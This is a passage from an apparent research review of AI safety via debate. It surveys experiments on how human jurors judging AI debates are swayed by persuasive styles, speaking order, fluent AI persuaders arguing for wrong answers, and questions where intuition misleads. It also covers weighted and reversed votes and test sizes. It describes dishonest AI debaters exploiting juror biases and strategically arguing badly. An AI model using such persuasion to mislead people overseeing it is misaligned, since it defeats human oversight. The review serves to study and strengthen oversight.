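*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) uses 68 debates built from four short detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The jurors had not read the story, and the debaters could interpret its facts but not invent new ones. Each side described the case, argued for its accusation and gave a rebuttal.

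Four of the debates, one for each story, had no manipulation. In each of the others, one side used one of four styles: anchoring the case to an early point, greater length, professional-sounding jargon, or fallacious reasoning. The side using the style accused the culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. The researchers recruited people online, had each judge a single debate, and paid a small bonus for a correct verdict. After exclusions, 369 people remained.

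The styles moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the verdicts when it used a style and 49.7% when its opponent did, and the average effect is half that difference. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each style had too few jurors to establish an effect for it alone.

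In the debates without a manipulation, the side that spoke first won 70.8% of the verdicts, more than it won when it used a persuasive style. Only 72 people judged these debates, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, there is better evidence that the styles helped the second speaker than that they helped the first.

Liu and colleagues estimate that a style multiplied the odds of winning by 1.44, which is a lead of about 64 Elo points, with an interval from about 22 to 105. If the model holds, giving this lead to the debater on the wrong side would lower accuracy from 60% to 51%, nearly cancelling the truth advantage that lay readers showed in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. The effect would be much smaller for judges who can rely on verified quotations, whose accuracy would fall from 88% to 84%.

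In the detective debates there was hardly any truth advantage to cancel. Over all 369 people, accuracy was about 51.5%. How much it depended on which side used the style follows from two totals for the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate: 153 chose the culprit, and 174 chose the side with the style. Let c be the number of correct verdicts when the true side had the style, and d the number when the false side had it. Then

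c + d = 153.

The people who chose the side with the style are the c who were right in the first group and everyone who was wrong in the second. If the second group had 149 people, about half the total, then

c + (149 − d) = 174.

Solving the two equations gives c = 89 and d = 64. By this derivation, jurors were right about 60% of the time when the true side used the style, and about 43% of the time when the false side did. The interval around 43% runs from roughly 35% to 51%, so the evidence that the false side's use of the style pushed these jurors' accuracy below 50% is suggestive but not conclusive.

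The 43% is also an average over four stories. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy ranged from 72% on a story about a missing quarterback to 29% on one about a stolen briefcase. A large panel would probably have been right about the quarterback and wrong about the briefcase, whichever side had the more persuasive style.

### How far the detective debates resemble real ones

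The experiment didn't let the opponent respond to the restyled argument, which is part of how debate is supposed to work. When the researchers gave one side a new style, they rewrote only that side's argument and rebuttal, so the opponent's rebuttal still replied to the plain version. A live opponent could have named the fallacy or translated the jargon, and might have won back some of the 8.6 points.

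The researchers also had six AI models judge each debate before showing it to people. A manipulated debate passed only if at least one model's judgement shifted towards the side using the style and none shifted away. The result therefore overstates the effect of using jargon or length arbitrarily. It may be closer to the effect a capable liar would have, since a liar could also draft several arguments and test them on an AI judge. Liu and colleagues did not compare screened debates with unscreened ones, so it isn't clear how much screening increased the effect. But arguments that worked on AI judges also swayed people, which is some evidence that tricks learned from AI judges would work on a lay panel.

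The longer arguments differed in substance as well as style, since they contained an extra reason with supporting facts. A juror who gives weight to additional evidence is not necessarily making a mistake.

The choice of wrong answer made the task harder. For each story, the researchers counted how many readers of a mystery website had called each innocent suspect guilty, subtracted the number who had called that suspect innocent, and picked the suspect with the highest total. Even so, in all four stories more readers had blamed the real culprit than the chosen suspect.

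Other features of the experiment probably made the liar weaker than it might be. The debaters followed style instructions and had not learned from experience what persuades people. They used one style at a time, did not adapt it to the juror, and could not lie about the facts.

Recognising the style did not make jurors more accurate. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But 52% of them were right about the culprit, against 51% of the others. The true side had the style as often as the false side, so distrusting it led to about as many wrong verdicts as it prevented. Confidence was no guide to accuracy either, since people who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time.

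### The side that speaks first

The largest difference in the experiment was between speaking orders, not among the four styles. Jurors were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the debates without a manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. If speaking order caused the overall difference, going first added about 75 Elo points, slightly more than a persuasive style did.

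The cause is hard to identify because the speaking order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and those two pairs of stories could differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to order. Jurors were most accurate on the quarterback story and one about a diamond necklace. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the quarterback story and apparently in the necklace story too.

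The votes on the mystery website offer a rough check. Of the guilty votes for either the culprit or the rival, the culprit received 84% in the quarterback story and 53% in the necklace story, compared with 58% and 86% in the other two. Readers of the full stories therefore found the second pair no harder than the first, which suggests that order did matter. The check is weak because the jurors saw only the facts that the debaters selected. A culprit who is obvious in the full story may be much less obvious in a six-part debate.

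In each stage of the detective debates, the side that went first gave its opponent the last word, so any order effect ran against the usual worry that judges favour the last speaker. When both sides write simultaneously, neither has the advantage of having read the other's latest argument, but one side still has to appear above the other in the transcript.

Organisers could instead run the debate twice, with each side opening once, and give each version to half the panel. Suppose jurors on a given question are 63% accurate when the true side opens and 41% accurate when the false side does. A panel of 101 that reads only the first version is right more than 99% of the time, and one that reads only the second is right about 3% of the time. A panel split between the two versions is right about 66% of the time, and its accuracy does not depend on a coin toss to decide who opens.

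### How large a lead in persuasion can be

Many more people have taken part in studies of a single persuader than in studies of debates between unequal opponents. Single-persuader studies can measure skill at persuasion, but they don't include an opponent who might expose a lie.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders who included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved participants 6.0 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have written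 in their place, the gap was 4.1 points.

Some of the results translate loosely into Elo points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. If each person counts as a match that the persuader wins or loses, AI led the human groups by roughly 100 to 190 points. In the model, a lead that large for the wrong side is more than enough to bring jurors' accuracy below 50% if they are right 60% of the time when the debaters are equal, but not if they are right 88% of the time.

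Much of this lead would probably disappear under the rules of a debate. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, averaging about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Debates usually give both sides the same word limit and let jurors read at their own pace, so a debater could not win just by writing more.

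The findings about accuracy are more worrying for a panel. Across the human and AI persuaders, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also had little sense of when someone was misleading them, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. In a debate, the opponent could point out inaccurate claims, but each correction uses words it needs for its own case.

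The policy questions had no correct answers, so the study provides no evidence about the truth advantage. It also compares AI with people, and the gap between two AI debaters could be much smaller. Its results apply most directly to a panel that hears a human expert argue against an AI.

### Truth and falsehood from the same persuader

Researchers can compare honest and dishonest persuasion by using questions with correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, misleading intuitions and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The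 quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. The persuaders changed this as follows:

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the correct answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

A dishonest AI with nobody to contradict it lowered average accuracy by 15 percentage points, but accuracy stayed above 50% because most people would have answered correctly without help. False arguments were nearly as persuasive as true ones. On the Elo scale, Claude's honest arguments were worth about 119 points and its dishonest ones about 113. For the human persuaders, the figures were about 71 and 61.

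These numbers allow a rough guess about a debate in which Claude lies and a person tells the truth. If the two persuaders' effects add up, which the experiment did not test, Claude has a net lead of about 42 points. Accuracy would then fall to about 65% on questions that 70.2% of people would answer correctly alone, and to about 44% on questions that 50% would answer correctly alone. The guess leaves out rebuttal, since neither persuader had to answer the other, and having an opponent made a large difference in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

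Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that Claude may have persuaded people by sounding more certain, because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this in their conversations, where AI used fewer such words than people did. They attribute the AI's lead to how much information it supplied. Their explanation has stronger support because the AI's lead vanished when they changed its speed and length, while the link with confident language is only a correlation. The difference matters to organisers because a word limit can restrict how much information both sides supply, but can't stop a liar from sounding certain.

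The quiz takers became somewhat harder to fool. Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards. A juror who reads one debate and votes once has no chance to learn from experience that a debater may be misleading.

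### When being wrong leaves no mark

Even after several conversations, people may not learn to distrust an AI assistant that is consistently wrong if nobody tells them whether their own answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. On the first four questions, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

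Participants who never saw the correct answers trusted both assistants equally. When the last question was one they felt unsure about, the assistant with a perfect record persuaded 90% of them and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%. In another experiment, participants had already answered the last question correctly, with about 95% confidence. The assistant that had always been wrong still talked 48% of them out of the correct answer, and the one with the perfect record talked 38% out of it. That difference could be chance. When participants saw the correct answer after each question, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 21% and the one with the perfect record persuaded 67%.

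A panel that judges a series of debates without learning the correct answers is like the participants who got no feedback. It could keep believing a skilled liar for as long as the debates continue.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the AI was more persuasive when it was right. They pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record gave no clue to whether it was right. It persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. They estimated that this gap was about 1 percentage point among people who began 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points among those who began 90% confident. Most of the difference came from people who were confident and correct, because they resisted false arguments more than others did.

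This is discouraging for panels on technical subjects, where jurors will often be unsure. Their own knowledge would do little to stop a lying debater from persuading them, and nearly all of the truth advantage would have to come from the opposing debater. Choosing jurors by their confidence isn't safe either, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Human persuaders seemed to have more trouble than the AI when arguing for false answers. In the last experiment, their success rate fell from 65% with true answers to 33% with false ones, while the AI's fell from 78% to 63%. This would fit the idea that a more skilled persuader depends less on being right. But the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, and the human persuaders may have struggled partly because they knew little about the subjects.

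The main obstacle to applying these results to debate is again that the AI had no opponent. When it argued for a false answer, it made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations, so an honest opponent would almost always have had something to attack. Participants had to find these false statements on their own. They also earned nothing for being right, which may have made them quicker to give in. Jones and colleagues propose testing Khan and colleagues' debate format on questions like those in their own study, which would show how much of the truth advantage an opponent can restore.

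### Checking an answer and believing it more

Jurors may not be able to protect themselves by looking things up. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. For each question, they saw its answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

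After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller in those cases. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was correct. Participants' final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received research suggestions from GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting every one. A panel of any size that did so would get 12 of the 48 questions wrong.

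The freelancers in this experiment had to find the flaw in an answer themselves. A debate should help, because an opposing debater has every reason to find the flaw and show it to them. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates in which the two sides reply to each other. In a smaller preliminary experiment with a weaker AI, people who chatted with it and also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with it. The AI alone scored 75%, so people did not improve on its answers even after reading both arguments.

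A debate could also lose its advantage if jurors know which answer a trusted AI gave before the arguments began. They might then read the transcript as the freelancers read the web, counting each point as support for that answer and treating a weak rebuttal as further confirmation. If the answer is wrong, jurors may favour the debater defending it before they read its arguments.

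## Questions on which lay intuition points the wrong way

On some questions, most people choose the wrong answer before any debater has tried to mislead them. The theorem on misleading questions implies that if most people still choose the wrong answer after the debate, a large panel will almost always get the question wrong. How much this matters depends on how common such questions are among those panels judge, and whether organisers can recognise them in advance.

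### Surer when wrong

Koriat (2012) argues in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* that confidence follows what most people think, whether or not it is true. In the paper's examples, when two people disagree, the more confident one is more likely to be right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

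In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) gave 41 psychology students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat had deliberately included many deceptive questions. On the 13 questions that at least 28 students got wrong, the students were right only 22.9% of the time, but their confidence averaged 69.2%. On these questions, they were about five percentage points more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, and they chose the wrong answer faster. The better-informed half of the students showed the same pattern.

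Over all 105 questions, the students were right about 58% of the time, even though more than three-quarters of their answers to the 13 misleading questions were wrong. The lay readers of AI debates in the experiments by Carro and colleagues had almost the same average.

Koriat explains the pattern with a model in which people recall a few considerations from a shared pool. They choose the answer that most of these considerations favour, and feel surer the more the considerations agree. Suppose 60% of the pool favours the wrong answer and each juror recalls three considerations at random. About 65% of jurors will choose the wrong answer. All three considerations agree for a third of those jurors, compared with 18% of the jurors who choose correctly. The jurors who are wrong will therefore feel surer on average, even though no juror has influenced another.

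Koriat also tested what happens when a pair of people follows its more confident member. In two experiments, people working alone judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger. Koriat then combined them into 39 pairs on paper and, for each question, took the answer of whichever member was more confident.

| Whose answer counts | Questions that most people got right | Questions that most people got wrong |
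|---|---|---|
| Either member, at random | 82.6% correct | 25.9% correct |
| The more confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| The less confident member | 79.2% | 31.9% |

Following the more confident panel member improved good answers but worsened bad ones. Following the less confident member would still leave a panel wrong more than two-thirds of the time on the misleading questions.

These pairs never met, but Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, also tested real discussion and found that it improved accuracy where individuals did better than chance and reduced it where they did worse. If confident members dominate a discussion, as Koriat assumes, a panel that talks before voting will tend to exaggerate its initial lean.

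An outsider who cannot tell which questions are misleading will usually do well to trust the confident majority, because most ordinary questions are not misleading. But the majority looks just as confident when it is wrong. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, commenting on these results in the magazine The Psychologist, called it an open question whether any cue can identify in advance the problems that crowds get wrong.

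### A crowd that bet and did not learn

In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) tested whether people do better with money at stake and a chance to see their mistakes. American football fans wagered more than $20,000 over a season against point spreads, which handicap the stronger team. If the spread is 10 points, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than 10.

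Bookmakers set point spreads so that either bet has a roughly equal chance of winning. Simmons and colleagues raised the spreads so that the favourite would usually fail to win by enough, making the underdog the better bet most of the time. The crowd picked the favourite 89% of the time, according to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a press release about the study. Telling bettors that the spreads had been raised reduced that share only to 83%.

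The crowd also didn't learn from a season of results. Its preference for favourites grew over time, which Simmons and colleagues link to how people explained their wins and losses. A bettor who attributes wins to good judgement and losses to bad luck will come to trust the same intuition more. Feedback made people much harder to fool in Jones and colleagues' experiment, but each answer there was plainly right or wrong and chance played no part. Feedback may help less on questions about uncertain events, where a bad choice often turns out well.

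When Simmons and colleagues asked fans to estimate how many points one team would win by, instead of choosing a side against the spread, the crowd did much better and its predictions were no longer biased. This is probably because choosing a side leads people to answer the easier question of who will win. Organisers of an AI debate could similarly ask jurors to estimate a quantity, then derive the vote from their estimates. Nobody knows yet whether this would help jurors who have just read two persuasive arguments.

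With ordinary spreads, the same intuition does little harm. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, asked 248 people about 44 professional basketball games, using spreads calculated from the teams' records. In 34 of the games, most participants chose the favourite, and they were more likely to do so in games where people could quickly name the probable winner. Favourites beat the spread in 26 of the 44 games, but how people bet on a game was not reliably related to whether its favourite beat the spread. Over three earlier seasons of real betting, underdogs had beaten the spread about 51% of the time, so someone who always backed favourites would have been right almost half the time.

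Whoever sets the spread therefore decides how much the bias costs bettors. Simmons and colleagues set it to expose the error, and bookmakers can set it to profit from the error. Using the prices and amounts of bets over a football season, Levitt (2002) found that bookmakers predict games better than bettors do and choose prices that exploit bettors' biases. A debater that can choose which step of an argument to dispute has a similar opportunity to exploit jurors' biases.

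### What an opponent could say

An opposing debater can correct some errors of intuition more easily than others. The easiest is probably a quick answer that stops people from looking for the right one. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents. An opponent only has to point out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Jurors can check this themselves, and they can check the right answer, 5 cents, the same way.

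Statistical evidence is harder. In an experiment in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987), 73 students read about a murder whose victim had wounded the killer with a knife. The killer had a blood type found in one person in 100. A detective noticed a neighbour wearing a bandage, put the chance that the neighbour was guilty at 10%, and then learned that he had the same blood type as the killer. The students had to say what the detective should now think.

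Students read two fallacious arguments about a blood match. The prosecution argued that there was only a 1% chance that the blood came from someone else, so the suspect was 99% likely to be guilty. The defence argued that about 2,000 people in the city had this blood type, so the match had very little relevance. The defence's argument convinced 68.5% of the students and the prosecution's convinced 28.8%. Only 22% saw that both were wrong. In 56% of their answers, students left the estimate of guilt at 10%, as if the match had no value.

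The right figure is about 92%. Of 1,000 suspects like this one, about 100 would be guilty, and all of those would match. About nine of the 900 innocent suspects would also match by chance, so 100 of the 109 matching suspects would be guilty. An honest debater could show jurors this count and add that hardly any of the 2,000 people with the blood type live near the victim and wear a bandage.

A debater could correct the prosecution's reasoning with an example from Thompson and Schumann. Suppose every lawyer owns a briefcase, but only one person in ten does. It doesn't follow that a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, because most briefcase owners do other work. In the murder case, the prosecution's answer was nearly right only because the detective already had some reason to suspect the neighbour. If he had started with a one in 1,000 chance that the neighbour was guilty, the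 match would have raised it to only about 9%.

The students' average estimate was 28%. If they had voted on whether the suspect was more likely guilty than innocent, most would presumably have chosen the wrong answer. But neither side had offered a correct argument, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would have judged a debate with one honest side. Of the 37 students who had so far read only the prosecution's argument, 18 still left the estimate at 10%. Thompson and Schumann suspect that the argument was so weak that some students disregarded the evidence altogether. An honest debater who overstates a sound case could have the same effect.

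Factual misconceptions, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, depend less on reasoning. The honest debater can say that the federal parliament sits in Canberra and that Sydney comes to mind because it is larger and more famous. Jurors who cannot look this up have to decide whom to believe. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people with mistaken beliefs. But at the overall rates found there, it would not produce a correct majority on Koriat's 13 misleading questions, where fewer than a quarter of answers were right to begin with.

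On some policy questions, the public differs from specialists consistently in one direction. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan compared how ordinary Americans and economists answered a 1996 survey. The public was more pessimistic about the economy and more suspicious of markets and foreign trade. For example, the public tended to blame a rise in petrol prices on oil companies seeking higher profits, while economists pointed to supply and demand. Caplan argued that these errors are systematic, so a vote would not cancel them out. An opposing debater could point out that oil companies want profits just as much in years when petrol prices fall, so the wish for profit cannot by itself explain a rise.

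Critics reply that specialists have biases too. Economists earn more than most people and have safer jobs, which may make open markets look better to them. Caplan adjusted for income, job security and political views, and much of the gap between economists and the public remained. The adjustment cannot show whether training in economics corrects people's errors or teaches economists new errors that they share. A gap between specialists and the public is therefore a reason to suspect that a question misleads lay people, but it doesn't prove that the public is wrong. A debater on the specialists' side would do better to present the specialists' reasons than to cite their agreement.

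### Trick questions and fair samples

Most of these examples come from researchers who were looking for errors. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) explains why this matters. When people are asked which of two cities is larger, they rely on cues, such as whether a city has a famous football team or is a state capital. These cues are right more often than not, so people should do well on randomly drawn pairs of cities, and their confidence should roughly match their accuracy. If a researcher picks pairs for which the cues fail, people will do badly and be overconfident. The psychologist Peter Juslin also argued that much of the overconfidence in earlier studies came from how researchers had selected questions.

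In a study from the 1970s, Koriat asked people to match pairs of words from languages they did not know with pairs of English opposites, such as "beautiful" and "ugly". They were right 58.1% of the time, and more often when they felt surer. Koriat then repeated the task, changing only the selection of words to include many pairs that people tend to get wrong. On those pairs, people felt surer of their wrong guesses than of their right ones.

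Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argues that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning don't violate probability theory. Many concern the chance of a single event, and the apparent errors can disappear when researchers distinguish such chances from frequencies, as in "20 out of 1,000 people". Another experiment by Thompson and Schumann gives this idea mixed support. Students read about a robber who had left a hair in a ski mask, and the hair matched the suspect's. Some were told that an innocent person would have only a 2% chance of matching. Others were told that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Only 4% of students committed the prosecutor's fallacy with the second wording, compared with 22% with the first. But the second wording also lowered the average estimate of guilt from 72% to 53%, which was further from the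 roughly 93% implied by the students' own starting estimates.

Other researchers have disputed the claim that fair sampling removes overconfidence. The fairly sampled questions in the early studies were often also easier, and people are less overconfident on easy questions regardless of how they were selected. For a panel, though, overconfidence matters less than how many questions in a fair sample have accuracy below one half. Jurors who are 70% accurate and 90% confident are badly overconfident, but a majority of them will still be right.

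*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) gives a rough idea of how common such questions are. The researchers put 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, ranging from dog breeds and flags to logic puzzles and civil rights, to about 1,700 people. Each question received more than a hundred answers on average. For each subject, students found a source of questions, such as a list of all countries, and picked 20 at random. On the 600 multiple-choice questions, the most popular answer was right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

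When a question has several options, the most popular answer can be wrong even though most people could still choose correctly between that answer and the right one. But if a debate set the correct answer against the most popular wrong one, and people who preferred some other answer split evenly between the two, most people would start on the wrong side for the remaining 28% of questions. This is a loose estimate, since Simoiu and colleagues left out questions that nearly everyone would know, and nobody had argued for either answer. Debate would correct some of these majorities. Still, the estimate suggests that misleading questions, though a minority, are too common for organisers to ignore, even when nobody has deliberately selected them.

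The crowd also did worse when people could see which answers were leading, because early mistakes attracted more votes. In that condition, the most popular answer was right 67% of the time. A panel that votes in secret avoids this problem.

### The questions that reach a panel

Questions reach a panel because someone disputes the answer, so they are not a random sample of everything people might be asked. Disputes are more likely where the obvious answer is wrong, since specialists then contradict what most people believe.

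Even a mild preference of this kind can greatly change the mix of questions that reach a panel. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions in some field are misleading, and 40% of the misleading questions lead to a dispute that goes to a panel, but only 5% of the others do. The panel then sees 40 misleading questions and 45 others, so 47% of its questions are misleading. This could happen even if Gigerenzer and Juslin are entirely right about ordinary questions in that field.

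Selection can also work in the panel's favour. If organisers call a panel whenever an AI system contradicts common sense, and the system is usually wrong, the panel will see many questions on which lay intuition is right. Other questions are disputed because the evidence is evenly balanced, which would put jurors' accuracy near one half instead of far below it. So organisers can't assume that disputed questions are a fair sample, and they need data to tell how biased the sample is. They could collect it by recording the questions they send to panels and checking the verdicts on those that are later settled. This would still miss the questions that stay unsettled, which may be the most misleading.

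The debate experiments do not fill this gap. Their tempting wrong answers make the questions harder than randomly sampled ones, but no more like the questions a real panel would receive.

### What "correct" could mean for values and strategy

Many of the questions people most want to put to a panel are about what to do. Jury theorems cover such questions only if one of the answers is correct regardless of how the panel votes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a decision to act can meet this condition. For example, whether a court's decision to convict is correct depends on what the defendant did. Whether values and preferences can be correct is more controversial.

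The natural standard for a question of strategy is the outcome. Suppose a coastal town must choose between building a sea wall and moving its lowest houses inland, and everyone agrees that the better plan is the one that costs less over fifty years, including flood damage. One plan is then correct, so jurors' accuracy can be above or below 50%. Measuring that accuracy is difficult because the town will see only the result of the plan it chose, and a sensible plan may fail through bad luck. Researchers could instead ask jurors for predictions that can be checked within a few years, such as the cost of the first stretch of wall, or use past cases in which similar towns chose differently.

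Some philosophers hold that moral questions also have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, the one-half line applies to moral questions in principle. But to find out whether jurors are above or below it, researchers would need a list of correct answers reached independently of the jurors. They could use moral questions that now seem settled, such as whether slavery was wrong, but people today find those easy. High accuracy on them would be weak evidence of accuracy on the questions that still divide people, which is the problem of unfair samples again.

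A second possible standard is what people would think after more time, information and discussion. Researchers can measure this, at least roughly, by recording how jurors vote after a debate, letting them study the question for several weeks, and asking again. The share who keep their answer shows how well the first vote predicted their considered judgement. But this measure counts a mistake as correct if jurors still believe it after the weeks of study.

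A jury's measured accuracy also depends on whether votes are compared with each juror's own later view or with the later view of the majority. Suppose 60% of the public would support a plan after careful study and 40% would oppose it. After a debate, 70% of the eventual supporters vote for the plan, and 90% of the eventual opponents vote against it. Then 78% of people vote as they would after careful study, but only 46% vote for the plan (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1), so a large panel will probably reject a plan that most of the public would support after careful study.

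Organisers could also count an answer as correct if informed people agree on it. Caplan used a version of this standard when he estimated what the public would believe if it had economists' training but kept its own income and politics. With this standard, researchers can measure how far lay jurors are from informed opinion and whether a debate brings them closer, but not whether informed opinion is right. Where informed people disagree because they want different things, the standard provides no correct answer, and the view of a small majority would be a poor substitute.

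Others think that questions of value have no correct answer. On this view, accuracy is undefined, so a jury can't do better or worse than a coin flip. A panel that votes 55 to 46 for lower taxes over better parks has reported a preference, and a larger panel would report the public's preference more precisely. Organisers can still check whether the panel represents the public, and whether the result would change if the debaters swapped places or one of them wrote more smoothly. If either change would alter the vote, it is a poor report of what people want, even if no answer is correct.

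Most policy questions mix facts and values, so the coin-flip comparison can apply to one part and not the other. Suppose a city is deciding whether to ban wood-burning stoves. Every juror would support a ban that prevents at least 100 hospital admissions a year, and the true figure is 150. If a debater persuades 60% of them that the figure is below 100, the jury will probably vote against the ban, even though it meets every juror's standard. If organisers ask jurors separately how many admissions the ban would prevent and how many would justify it, they can at least see which answer decided the vote.

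## Whether a panel below one half can be detected and repaired

If 45% of jurors would answer a question correctly, a panel of 101 gets it wrong about 84% of the time. Organisers who knew this could announce the opposite verdict and be right 84% of the time, so a panel below one half would be as useful to them as one above it. But organisers who don't know the answer usually can't tell which kind of panel they have.

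### Votes with negative weight

Organisers who knew each juror's accuracy, p, could do better than a simple majority by giving each vote a weight of

log(p / (1 − p)).

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives this result by assuming that jurors vote independently and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. A juror who votes correctly with probability p is then p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote for an answer if it is correct as if it is wrong. These ratios multiply across jurors, so their logarithms add, and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be correct.

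Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of a panel with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the stronger members alone. A weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the three weaker members decide the result only when the two stronger ones disagree.

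A juror's log-odds weight is zero at 50% accuracy and negative below it. With natural logarithms, it is 2.2 for a juror who is right 90% of the time and −2.2 for one who is right 10% of the time. Romaniega Sancho (2021) points out in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that a negative weight has the same effect as reversing that person's vote. In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) use the term "anti-dictator" for a voter whose advice the group should always reverse. For example, if one of two voters is right 60% of the time and the other 20%, the group does best by always doing the opposite of what the second recommends, and it is then right 80% of the time.

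People can be wrong reliably enough on particular questions to warrant negative weights, though Abramowitz and colleagues would like to believe that jurors never are, and think such weights suit faulty sensors better. Koriat's students were right less than a quarter of the time on the 13 misleading questions, although they were right more often than not on the others. A weight based on a person's overall record would therefore be positive on the misleading questions, where it should be negative.

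Jurors' average accuracy over a class of questions isn't enough to justify reversal either, because organisers need to know how often panels are wrong. In the earlier mixture of questions with a 41% average, a very large panel is right 60% of the time, so reversing every verdict would reduce its accuracy to 40%. In the mixture with a 65% average, reversal would raise a very large panel's accuracy from 40% to 60%.

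Reversing the panel's verdicts could also stop working once debaters learn of it. Each debater would then have a reason to argue badly for its own answer, and the pattern of errors that justified the reversal may disappear.

### Rating jurors without the answers

Shapley and Grofman suggest three ways to define "accuracy" so that it can be measured. Organisers could define the correct answer as whatever an infinitely large electorate would choose, score jurors on their past predictions, or ask them to rate one another. The first method makes a large panel right by definition, so it can't reveal an error that most people share. Mutual ratings have a similar weakness, because jurors who share an error will tend to rate one another highly.

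Abramowitz and colleagues show how such ratings go wrong. In their model, a supervisor who doesn't know the answers judges each voter by how often the two of them agree. If the supervisor's own accuracy is s and the voter's is p, they agree with probability

sp + (1 − s)(1 − p).

Suppose the supervisor is right 40% of the time. A voter who is right 70% of the time will agree with the supervisor 46% of the time and receive a negative weight, while a voter who is right 30% of the time will agree 54% of the time and receive a positive one. Every weight has the wrong sign whenever the supervisor is right less than half the time, and the correct sign if the supervisor is even slightly above half. On a misleading question, most potential supervisors are below half.

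That leaves the second method, which is to see how jurors do on questions with known answers.

### How many votes a test needs

Suppose organisers want to show that jurors are below one half. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if the true accuracy is 50%, and want an 80% chance of detecting the problem if the true accuracy is p. The number of independent votes they need is about

(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (0.5 − p)².

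For p = 0.45 this gives 616 votes, and the organisers would conclude that jurors are right less than half the time if 287 or fewer of those votes were correct. For p = 0.41 it gives 189 votes, and for p = 0.49 about 15,500.

These figures apply if all the votes are about one debate, or if every vote is about a different randomly chosen question. Most experiments fall in between, with several people judging each question. Their results are correlated, because some questions are easier than others. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* includes a formula that converts J correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

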